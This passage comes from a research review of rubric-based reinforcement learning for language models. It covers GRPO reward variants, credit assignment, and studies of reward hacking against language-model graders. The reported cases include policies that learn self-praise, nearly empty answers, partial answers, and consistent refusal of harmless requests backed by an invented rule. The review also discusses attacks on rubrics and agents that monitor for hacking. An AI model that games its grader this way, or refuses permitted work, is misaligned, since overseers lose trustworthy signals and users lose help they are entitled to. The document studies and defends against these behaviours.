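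On Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for research reports, the best tournament setting reached 55.1 after the second pass through the data. Exhaustive pairwise comparison reached 50.6, the sum of separate criterion scores 41.2 and a single overall score 32.1. This is good evidence that comparisons suit GRPO better than ordinary scoring. The evidence for tournaments over plain pairwise comparison is much weaker, because the ten tournament settings ranged from 46.0 to 55.1, with an average of 51.8, and their order changed greatly between the two checkpoints, with one setting moving from last to first.

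GDPO, which uses separate criterion scores but normalises each part of the reward before combining them, reached 50.7. Much of the advantage may therefore come from balancing the criteria, which does not require comparisons. The same Qwen2.5-72B model graded the reports in training and in these tests, though Yang and colleagues report that the method also works with other graders.

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep ordinary scores but use only their order. The best of $G$ responses gets an advantage of +2, the worst −2, and the rest lie at equal intervals:

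$$\hat{A}_i = 2 - \frac{4(\text{rank}_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

Under the weighted sum, the warfarin answers A, C, B and D would get advantages of +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2. An outlier can no longer dominate the group, but the method treats a difference of 0.02 like one of 0.5. GRPO magnifies small differences only when all the scores in a group are close together, while ranking does so in every group. The formula also requires a distinct rank for every response, so three answers with the same gated reward of zero would get three different advantages unless the code averages their ranks.

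Choi and colleagues avoided most ties by using a reward model with continuous scores. In a summarisation task, their 8-billion-parameter policy reached GRPO's final validation score after 100 steps, and a grader preferred its summaries to those of the final GRPO policy in 52% of comparisons. Part of this speed may come from larger updates, so a higher learning rate might have sped up GRPO too. With eight responses, the average squared advantage is 1.71 with rank-based advantages and 1 with GRPO, and the researchers link larger gradients to faster drift from the starting model.

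### Credit for parts of an output

Every method so far gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, even when some steps are right and others are wrong. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to check each step in 1,000 mathematical solutions. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, yet the update would reinforce them. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and the update would discourage them.

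Their method has the grader identify the step to which each rubric item applies. Good practice and exceptional insight add to that step's reward, and known mistakes subtract from it. The training code compares each step's reward with the rewards for the same-numbered step in the other solutions. It then adds the normalised result to the usual advantage for a correct final answer, but only for the tokens in that step.

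Compared with a single rubric reward for the whole response, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.8 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. On problems from AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest, the share of solutions with a correct answer and no faulty step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. Endless self-correction fell from 48.1% to 26.5% of solutions. The comparison between steps is rough, because the third step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the third step of another, but training collapsed without this normalisation.

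Grad2Reward, from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, finds the relevant tokens without asking the grader to name them. When the grader passes a criterion, the method calculates how strongly that verdict depends on each token of the response. If $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector that represents token $t$ inside the grader and $z$ is the verdict, the token's score is

$$b_t = \mathbf{e}_t^\top \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_t} \log p(z)$$

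A softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the criterion's reward. The method needs one backward pass through the grader, so it requires access to the grader's parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, compared with 65.9 for ordinary GRPO.

The method tends to give the last words of a good response lower advantages than the first, whatever their quality. It credits each token with its own reward plus that of all later tokens, and compares the credits at every position with a single average. If a response's reward of 1 is spread evenly over four tokens, their credits are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

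*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to plan and then write a program in Triton, a language for fast code on graphics processors. Its *hierarchical reward decomposition* gives the plan's tokens and the code's tokens separate rewards, so that an error in the code need not lower the reward for a sound plan. "Hierarchical" here refers to the structure of the output, whereas the hierarchical rewards in the previous section rank requirements by importance. TritonRL also has a gate that sets the rewards for correctness and speed to zero unless a rule-based check and a language-model grader agree that the code does the work itself instead of calling a ready-made library.

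Researchers can also divide credit without a grader. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) train models that use search and calculation tools, and a second network estimates the chance of a correct final answer at each stage. A segment's advantage is the change in that estimate. If a search raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.7, a careless summary of the results lowers it to 0.5, and the final answer is still right (counted as 1), the three segments get +0.3, −0.2 and +0.5. These add up to 0.6, the difference between the outcome and the initial estimate. On three search benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 6.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method tested. The final reward depended only on whether the answer was right, but the same equations accept any value between 0 and 1, including a rubric score.

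Dividing credit within an answer works best when the fault lies in particular tokens, such as a wrong dose or a faulty step, because the update can discourage those tokens alone. Answer C's fault is a missing warning, so there are no particular tokens to discourage. The policy can learn to include the warning only from other responses in the group that include it.

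## What happens when a policy is trained against a grader

The previous section treated the grader's error rates as fixed, but they change during training because the grader scores the policy's current answers, and training changes those answers to raise their scores. Suppose a grader gives full marks to any answer with some odd feature and judges all other answers correctly 95% of the time. If only 1% of the untrained policy's answers have the feature, the grader's accuracy on a sample of them is still about 94%, and a developer could easily miss the flaw. But about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one such answer. If the other seven answers in the group score 0.5, the one with the feature gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success. The feature then becomes more common, appears in more groups and is reinforced more often. Once every answer has it, they all get full marks,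 and the scores carry no information about quality.

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller reward models on the preferences of a larger "gold-standard" model. As policies learned from the smaller models, the training reward kept rising, but the score from the gold-standard model began to fall. They called this *overoptimisation*.

### A bias that grows while the grader stays the same

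Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide the grader's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ much as in the earlier model of bias, into true quality $r_{\text{true}}(x,y)$, a bias $B(y)$ and random noise. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when, as training time $t$ passes,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B(y)] > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}(x,y)] \le 0$$

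The averages are over the policy's current responses, so the expected bias can grow even if the grader never changes. The definition also requires that true quality has stopped rising, so a policy that learns to exploit the grader's bias while its answers are still improving is not yet hacking.

In an ordinary run, nobody can observe quality and bias separately, so the researchers added a bias of their own. One grader scores the response against the rubric, and a second checks for a chosen feature, such as praise of the response itself. The reward is

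$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Both graders were copies of Qwen3.5-27B. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

With this reward, the average gap between the biased and clean scores is half the share of responses with the feature. The researchers date the onset of hacking to the step when roughly a fifth of responses have the feature (a gap of about 0.1) and it is also common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. This onset marks when the policy visibly exploits the bias, which may be earlier than the definition requires because none of the thresholds depends on whether the clean score has stopped rising.

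Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. In the other two, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | polite or reassuring closings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
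| VerInstruct | fixed three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among good and poor responses in the first 60 steps, before hacking began. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good responses than in poor ones. Policies generally found a bias sooner when its feature was more common in good responses, probably because training reinforced the two together. But there were only six runs, and both of the late ones involved self-praise, which may be slow to emerge for some other reason.

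After the onset, most shortcuts spread quickly, gaining at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained model managed the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%, so the policy may have needed to learn the format before it could exploit it. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the size of a bonus.

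The damage varied with the bias the policy learned. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and a policy trained without the added bias scored 47.4. The policies that learned favoured words and polite closings scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they kept some of the benefit of training, but the one that learned self-praise scored only 36.1. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, all three scored below the untrained model.

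Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the step where reward hacking begins. It can read the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate clean and bias scores. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut, measures how common that shortcut is at steps in between and narrows the range. Its best version found hacking in all six runs and placed the onset an average of 20 steps from the reference. Monitors that judged evenly spaced steps in isolation missed the hacking in three runs. Because every test run contained hacking, the test can't measure the false-alarm rate. The added features also left obvious traces in wording or layout, and a policy that exploits a grader's weak medical knowledge might not leave such traces.

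### The gap between training and reference graders

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines the errors that graders make without added bias. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric of yes-or-no criteria. They changed only the training grader, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, a panel of three reference graders (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the policy's responses to 300 test prompts per subject, using the same rubrics.

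The *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three reference graders reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader passes it at the current checkpoint but failed it at the previous one.

| Subject | Training grader | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
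| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, received higher scores from the reference panel in medicine, but their exploitation rate still rose by about 25 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

The rise in these rates is better evidence of hacking than their level. Even a policy that drifted without improving would gain credit for some criteria and lose it for others between checkpoints, and borderline cases that the training grader misjudges would be overrepresented among the gains. The rates can also miss some false credits, because they omit any criterion on which the panel is divided.

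The policy trained with the weak grader did improve. In medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. Stopping the weak-grader run near step 200 would have preserved its gain, but the decline was not visible in the training reward, which was highest at or near the end of every run.

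The researchers found a signal that needs no reference grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses $y$, and compare how probable those responses are under the policy with and without the rubric $C$:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, $\Delta$ closely followed the reference reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. When shown the rubric, even the untrained model earned a reference reward of 0.75 in medicine, about twice what any checkpoint of the weak-grader run achieved without it. The untrained model could therefore already meet most of the criteria when it knew what they were.

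Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 false credits and had language models classify the reasons. In 36.0% of cases, the grader passed a response that met only part of a compound criterion, such as the earlier one about bleeding and two signs to watch for. In another 34.6%, it credited a claim the response didn't state, such as by counting "these drugs interact" as a warning about bleeding. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic instead of the specific claim.

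The grading instructions required a "false" if any part of a criterion was missing, so the graders broke this rule in the partial cases. The second group also includes responses that made the main claim but left out a required reason or qualification, which account for 16.6% of all cases. Counting these and the compound criteria, just over half of the false credits were partial successes marked as full successes. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions.

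### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

Even when every verdict is correct, a policy can also gain reward without improving if the rubric leaves out something that matters. An answer about warfarin could meet all five criteria in the earlier example and still recommend a dangerous dose of another painkiller. A more accurate grader would not fix this if it judged only those criteria.

The researchers used two comparisons to separate the two causes, wrong verdicts and missing criteria. To expose wrong verdicts, they changed the grader and kept the rubric. To expose missing criteria, they kept the three reference graders and removed the rubric. They made the second comparison on the medical policy trained with the strong grader. With the rubric, the reference graders preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained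 model's answers on 78.4%.

| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was on criteria about errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long. Those that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

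These ratings probably overstate the decline. The graders had no rubric, but they were instructed to rate conciseness and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which partly explains their preference for the untrained model's short answers. On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the policy did not train on those rubrics and these graders did not see them. A simpler explanation is that the answers grew less on HealthBench, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

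A stronger training grader also reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The overall decline in GPT-5.4's ratings shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The signal $\Delta$ cannot detect the remaining decline because it measures progress toward answers written to satisfy the rubric.

### Credit for nearly empty answers

Some grader errors are much cruder than a missed condition. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an error they discovered when a training run collapsed. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no reasoning or result, yet the grader kept passing them.

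The researchers then tested ten nearly empty answers on a range of graders. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly passed them 51% of the time on average, Llama-3-70B 66% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 passed fewer than 1%, though their rates were higher on some other questions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 passed only 9%, so larger graders were not always harder to fool. Asking graders to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, but removing the question from the grader's prompt helped substantially.

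The policy found this weakness during training, but an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss it, because models asked to solve a problem rarely submit an empty answer.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The two graders trained on this mixture almost always rejected nearly empty answers, although the larger one still passed about 5% in a few tests. The smaller one also agreed well with people on 500 ordinary answers (kappa 0.90), so it had not simply become harsher. The added examples correct one known weakness in the grader, but later work shows that a policy can find others.

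### Graders that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders are harder to exploit if they reason at length before giving a score. Following the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference grader and had it score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 graders to reproduce those scores. Some of these graders gave a score directly. Others first learned to copy the reference grader's written reasoning, then were trained with a reward for matching its scores. Finally, they trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these graders on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps.

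The next table shows how closely each training grader agreed with the reference grader on a fixed set of responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The last column describes how the reference grader scored the policies late in training.

| Training grader | Agreement | Policies' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 0.88 | fell |
| 14B, scores directly with a rubric | 0.90 | fell |
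| 8B, reasons, but did not copy the reference's reasoning | 0.86 | fell |
| 4B, reasons, copied the reference's reasoning | 0.86 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasons, copied the reference's reasoning | 0.89 | kept rising |

Agreement on the fixed set did not predict the outcome of training. Two graders with an agreement of 0.86 led to opposite results, and the grader with the highest agreement led to hacking. Larger direct graders delayed the fall in reference score and raised the peak before it, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the original policy prevented the fall. Among the graders that had copied reasoning, those that wrote more reasoning produced policies with higher reference scores.

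The rising scores did not reflect better answers. The researchers read 100 outputs from one policy and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule against them and added a favourable assessment of its refusal. The reference grader gave such outputs high marks, even though its instructions already contained safeguards against tricks from earlier trials. It continued to do so after the researchers rewrote the instructions to target this behaviour.

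The trick also worked on a grader that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, this 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39% on hard prompts. A policy trained with a grader that compares answers in pairs scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. It invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The other two policies trained with reasoning graders did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so how well the trick works depends on the starting model.

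Reference scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, apparently once the policies had found an effective strategy. If the researchers had stopped at step 600, they might have reported a modest improvement and no sign of the exploit.

### When the reference grader is another model

In these experiments, the main evidence of hacking is a gap between the training grader and a reference grader, which is itself a language model. To see what such a gap can reveal, write $Q$ for the policy's average true quality, $B$ for the bias that both graders share, and $U_T$ and $U_R$ for the biases specific to the training and reference graders. Random errors average out, so the two average scores are

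$$T = Q + B + U_T, \qquad R = Q + B + U_R$$

and their difference is $T - R = U_T - U_R$. The shared bias cancels. A widening gap shows that the policy is exploiting something specific to the training grader, but a constant gap is compatible with any amount of exploitation of $B$.

This may explain the results for reasoning graders. A small grader that copies the reference grader's reasoning probably also copies some of its mistakes, which moves them from $U_T$ into $B$. A policy that exploits those mistakes scores well with both graders. Liu and colleagues therefore could not determine from the reference score whether copying had made the small grader better or just more similar to a fallible reference grader.

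The panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses models from three companies, which should reduce the bias its members share. But checks against human experts do not show that the panel is better than the strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B. On expert labels for medical answers, the panel's members had a macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.81, compared with 0.80 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.76 for the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. When the whole panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B passed, it is hard to know which is right, so the 15 to 28% exploitation rates under the strong grader are uncertain. The contrast between the strong and weak graders is more reliable because the experts' labels also support it. The two graders differed by only four or five points on fixed answers, yet the training runs that used them went very differently.

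People checked some part of each experiment, but seldom the trained policy's answers.

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | about 3,200 criteria per subject, on answers from GPT-4 models | macro-F1 of 0.79–0.81 for panel members |
| Zhao and colleagues | 500 answers to reasoning questions | kappa of 0.90 for the retrained 7B grader |
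| Wang and colleagues | responses from 24 training steps | average difference of 0.095 from the clean score, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 outputs of one trained policy | consistent use of the deceptive strategy |

In the last two studies, the readers were the researchers themselves. Five of the researchers in Wang and colleagues' study also labelled 120 responses for the rewarded features, without knowing which stage of training each came from, and agreed closely. Their agreement supports the dates of onset but does not show whether readers would have found the later responses worse. Liu and colleagues' inspection was the only check that overturned a reference grader's verdict, and it required only reading the outputs, without any expertise. The specialists' comparison of research plans in Goel and colleagues' study is a stronger check because the readers were independent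 and judged the final result.

### Whether partial success was the easier target

Partial credit lets a policy raise its reward without completing the task. The medical policy trained with the strong grader improved most on criteria that seem easy to meet. The share of safety disclaimers it included rose from 26% to 60%, and the share of required topics it mentioned from 35% to 58%. Criteria requiring a specific factual statement carried half the weight, but the share it met rose only from 21% to 34%. Because the reward was a weighted sum, the policy earned full credit for the easier gains whether or not it made the harder ones.

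Policies can also exploit all-or-nothing rewards. The grader in the collapsed run answered only yes or no, and it gave the full reward to answers that contained nothing. The refusals that Liu and colleagues found also received high scores despite making no progress on the task. Removing partial credit would not have helped in either case, because the graders scored worthless answers as successes. None of these experiments compared the amount of hacking when the same policy was trained with and without partial credit.

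The false credits for compound criteria came from yes-or-no verdicts, which were supposed to give no credit for partial success. Suppose a grader wrongly passes a half-met criterion 70% of the time and always passes a complete one. The policy then earns an average of 0.7 for doing half the work and only 0.3 more for finishing it. A grader that reliably gave half marks would give 0.5 for half the work and another 0.5 for finishing it. A lenient yes-or-no grader can therefore encourage partial success more than explicit partial credit does. The 70% rate may also rise during training as the policy learns which incomplete answers pass.

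## Making graders and rubrics harder to exploit

Remedies for reward hacking can address wrong verdicts from the grader, criteria missing from the rubric, or both. Some change how the grader processes a response. Others improve the rubric before training, revise it as the policy learns, or vary which criteria count at each training step.

### Letting a program check the answer

A grader that reads a response next to the correct answer may credit the response with a claim it doesn't contain. RLR3, the framework for image questions that puts a gate on essential criteria, divides the work to prevent this. When a criterion has a checkable answer, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. The model receives the question, the response and a description of the criterion, but not the target, so it cannot copy the correct value. It does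 not receive the image either, because it might work out the answer from the image and attribute that answer to the response.

Yu and colleagues provide programs for six kinds of value: text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points and boxes in an image. They do not allow rubrics to treat a judgement as a value. If the language model extracted "true" for a statement about where a man in a red hat was standing, the program would check only the word "true", and the model would still have decided whether the statement was true.

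About 39% of the criteria in the grader's training data have no checkable value. For these, the same language model acts as an ordinary grader. It reads a written reference answer, but not the image, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. In the warfarin example, a program could check the dose of an alternative painkiller, but a grader would still have to judge whether the warning about bleeding was clear enough for full marks.

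To train this grader, the researchers had several stronger models grade responses to about 18,000 questions and took the median score on each criterion. They rewarded the grader for using the required format and for matching the extracted values and scores. On held-out questions, it agreed with the stronger models on 95.0% of criteria, up from 71.7% before training. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 94.3%, so reinforcement learning added little. Rubrics had about three criteria each, and the trained grader made at least one error on 12.7% of responses.

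These figures measure agreement with other models, not with people. Agreement was 93.1% on the criteria scored 0, 0.5 or 1, but this combines all three scores, so it does not show how well the grader recognises partial success.

The researchers also tested the grader on 1,000 defective answers written by language models, 250 of each of four types: discussions of the problem with no final answer, off-topic answers, plausible wrong answers, and attempts to trick the grader. The table shows the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers, then how often it gave undeserved credit to each defective type.

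| Version of the grader | Ordinary answers (accuracy) | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Target visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown any benefit from hiding information or adding a program. On defective answers, these precautions usually reduced undeserved credit by one to four percentage points.

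Tricks still earned undeserved credit 18% of the time. They worked more often on criteria with a program check (21.4%) than on those without one (13.7%). In one trick, the answer includes a complicated formula and a claim that it simplifies to the required result. If the extractor simplifies the formula itself, the program may receive a correct value that the answer never gave. The audit used fixed answers, so it does not show how much a few percentage points matter once a policy trains against the grader.

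### Splitting broad criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, just over half of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. Rubric writers can make such errors less likely by splitting compound criteria. For example, a criterion that requires a warning of serious bleeding and two signs to watch for can become three criteria, one for the warning and one for each sign. An answer with the warning and one sign then meets two of the three.

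*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for splitting criteria that fail to distinguish between responses. A language model writes a first rubric after reading the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. Two filters then discard any criterion that largely repeats another, or that favours a response from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, the average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.

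The second filter relies on the assumption that the stronger model's response is better in every respect. It could discard a useful criterion that rewards brevity because the stronger model wrote more. The medical policy that nearly tripled the length of its answers shows why such criteria are worth keeping.

Adding criteria helps less if they repeat one another. Suppose each of $m$ equally weighted criteria favours the better of two responses by $\mu$ on average, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the noise in any two criteria has correlation $\rho$. The bound that Shen and colleagues derive then limits the probability of choosing the worse response to at most $e^{-R/2}$, where

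$$R = \frac{m\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]}$$

Going from 7 criteria to 20 makes $R$ nearly three times as large if the noise is independent, but only 19% larger if the noise has a correlation of 0.3. The researchers therefore estimate the correlations from unlabelled responses and adjust the weights so that a cluster of similar criteria does not dominate the total.

They tested the rubrics on 350 JudgeBench pairs, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on about 10,200 pairs that people had judged on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the better response.

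| Grading method | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written after reading sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Split and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o graded worse with a rubric written from the prompt alone than with no rubric. Much of the JudgeBench gain may come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote half of the sample responses. When GPT-4o wrote them all, accuracy with adjusted weights was only 62.3%. A rubric based on a stronger model's responses may simply give the grader that model's answers. The smaller gain on human preferences is better evidence for open-ended tasks.

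Shen and colleagues also trained two policies on 4,000 chat prompts. They report that the training reward rose by up to 160% with their rubrics and by 10 to 20% with earlier ones. However, each method's reward came from its own rubrics, and a demanding rubric gives low scores at first, which leaves more room for a large percentage increase.

The results on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, are more useful evidence. The 4-billion-parameter policy gained 12.5 points in completeness and 5.5 in accuracy, though longer answers could also make completeness rise more than accuracy.

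### Attacking the rubric in advance

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing and vague criteria by trying to exploit a rubric before any policy does. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia earns full marks.

Their method, RubricArmor, uses the following procedure.

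1. An attacker model writes an answer with a serious defect that still meets every criterion.
2. The grader checks that the answer earns full marks.
3. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The grader checks that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the valid criteria.

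The loop runs for up to seven rounds but stops after three in a row without an accepted revision. Later rounds use a record of earlier attacks and repairs.

On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics favoured the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best earlier method. The figure was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer without deliberate defects, so most of the gain seems to come from the deliberately flawed answers. The average rubric on JudgeBench grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria.

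The gain was sometimes much smaller when a stronger model wrote the rubrics. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

RubricArmor accepts a repair if the flawed answer loses any marks. Each criterion has the same weight, so an answer that fails one of five still earns 0.8, even though the quality judge found that it substantially fails the task. A weighted sum could therefore rank it above a sound answer that misses two minor points. Making the new criterion a gate would prevent this, but one mistake by the quality judge could then cause training to reject good answers.

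In training, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, usually by a small margin. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier rubrics. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, and every other rubric method came within two points of that.

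GPT-4.1 scored these results and GPT-4.1-mini graded the training responses, so the policies may have learned preferences that the two models share. The results are adjusted for length, so longer answers are unlikely to explain them, but the researchers did not track how far the training grader's scores drifted from a reference grader's.

### Rubrics for tasks that cannot be done

An honest answer sometimes has to leave part of a request unfulfilled. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rubrics written by language models reward such answers. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion that they do not support.

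One task requires a single percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contain no such figure. Claude Sonnet's rubric nevertheless gave 20 of its 100 points for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial existed. An attacker model followed that reasoning and scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no probability scored 36.

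Qin and colleagues tested how easily rubrics written by language models can be exploited. For each task, an attacker read the rubric and wrote an answer to score as high as possible. Another model then checked the answer against a written list of claims that an honest answer may and may not make. A rubric counted as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. On the 150 tasks given to all eleven rubric writers, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 especially difficult tasks, it ranged from 36% to 98%.

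On those 45 tasks, no attack succeeded against rubrics that followed the lists of permitted claims. A rubric can therefore reward honesty even on these tasks if its writer knows what the documents support. Adding safety instructions to the rubric writer's prompt did not close the gap.

The rates depend heavily on the model that checks for dishonest claims. For the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, three versions of the check found 15, 34 and 30 exploits. Claude Opus 5 was both the attacker and the checker in the main comparison, so its score of 8% is hard to compare with the others. The benchmark also includes 48 answerable tasks to detect rubrics that reward refusal too readily. Yang and colleagues cite this benchmark in their RubricArmor paper but report no results on it, so it is unclear whether their repairs would help on such tasks.

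### Revising the rubric during training

Repairs made before training cover only the weaknesses that an attacker model can find. DR Tulu instead changes its rubrics during training. Yang and colleagues review two earlier methods that do this. One turns differences between the policy's responses and reference responses into new criteria, and the other trains a rubric writer alongside the policy.

GRPO can still work when the rubric changes during training, as long as the grader uses the same version for every response in a group. But average rewards from steps with different versions are not comparable. A falling average may mean only that the rubric has become harder, so developers need a fixed test to see whether the policy is improving.

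The RubricArmor paper objects that these methods respond only to behaviour the policy has already shown. This delay could matter, because most shortcuts in the experiments with deliberately biased graders spread quickly once hacking began. A revision also depends on a model detecting the fault, so the reference grader that gave high marks to invented refusals would have been a poor source of new criteria.

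### Hiding some criteria at each step

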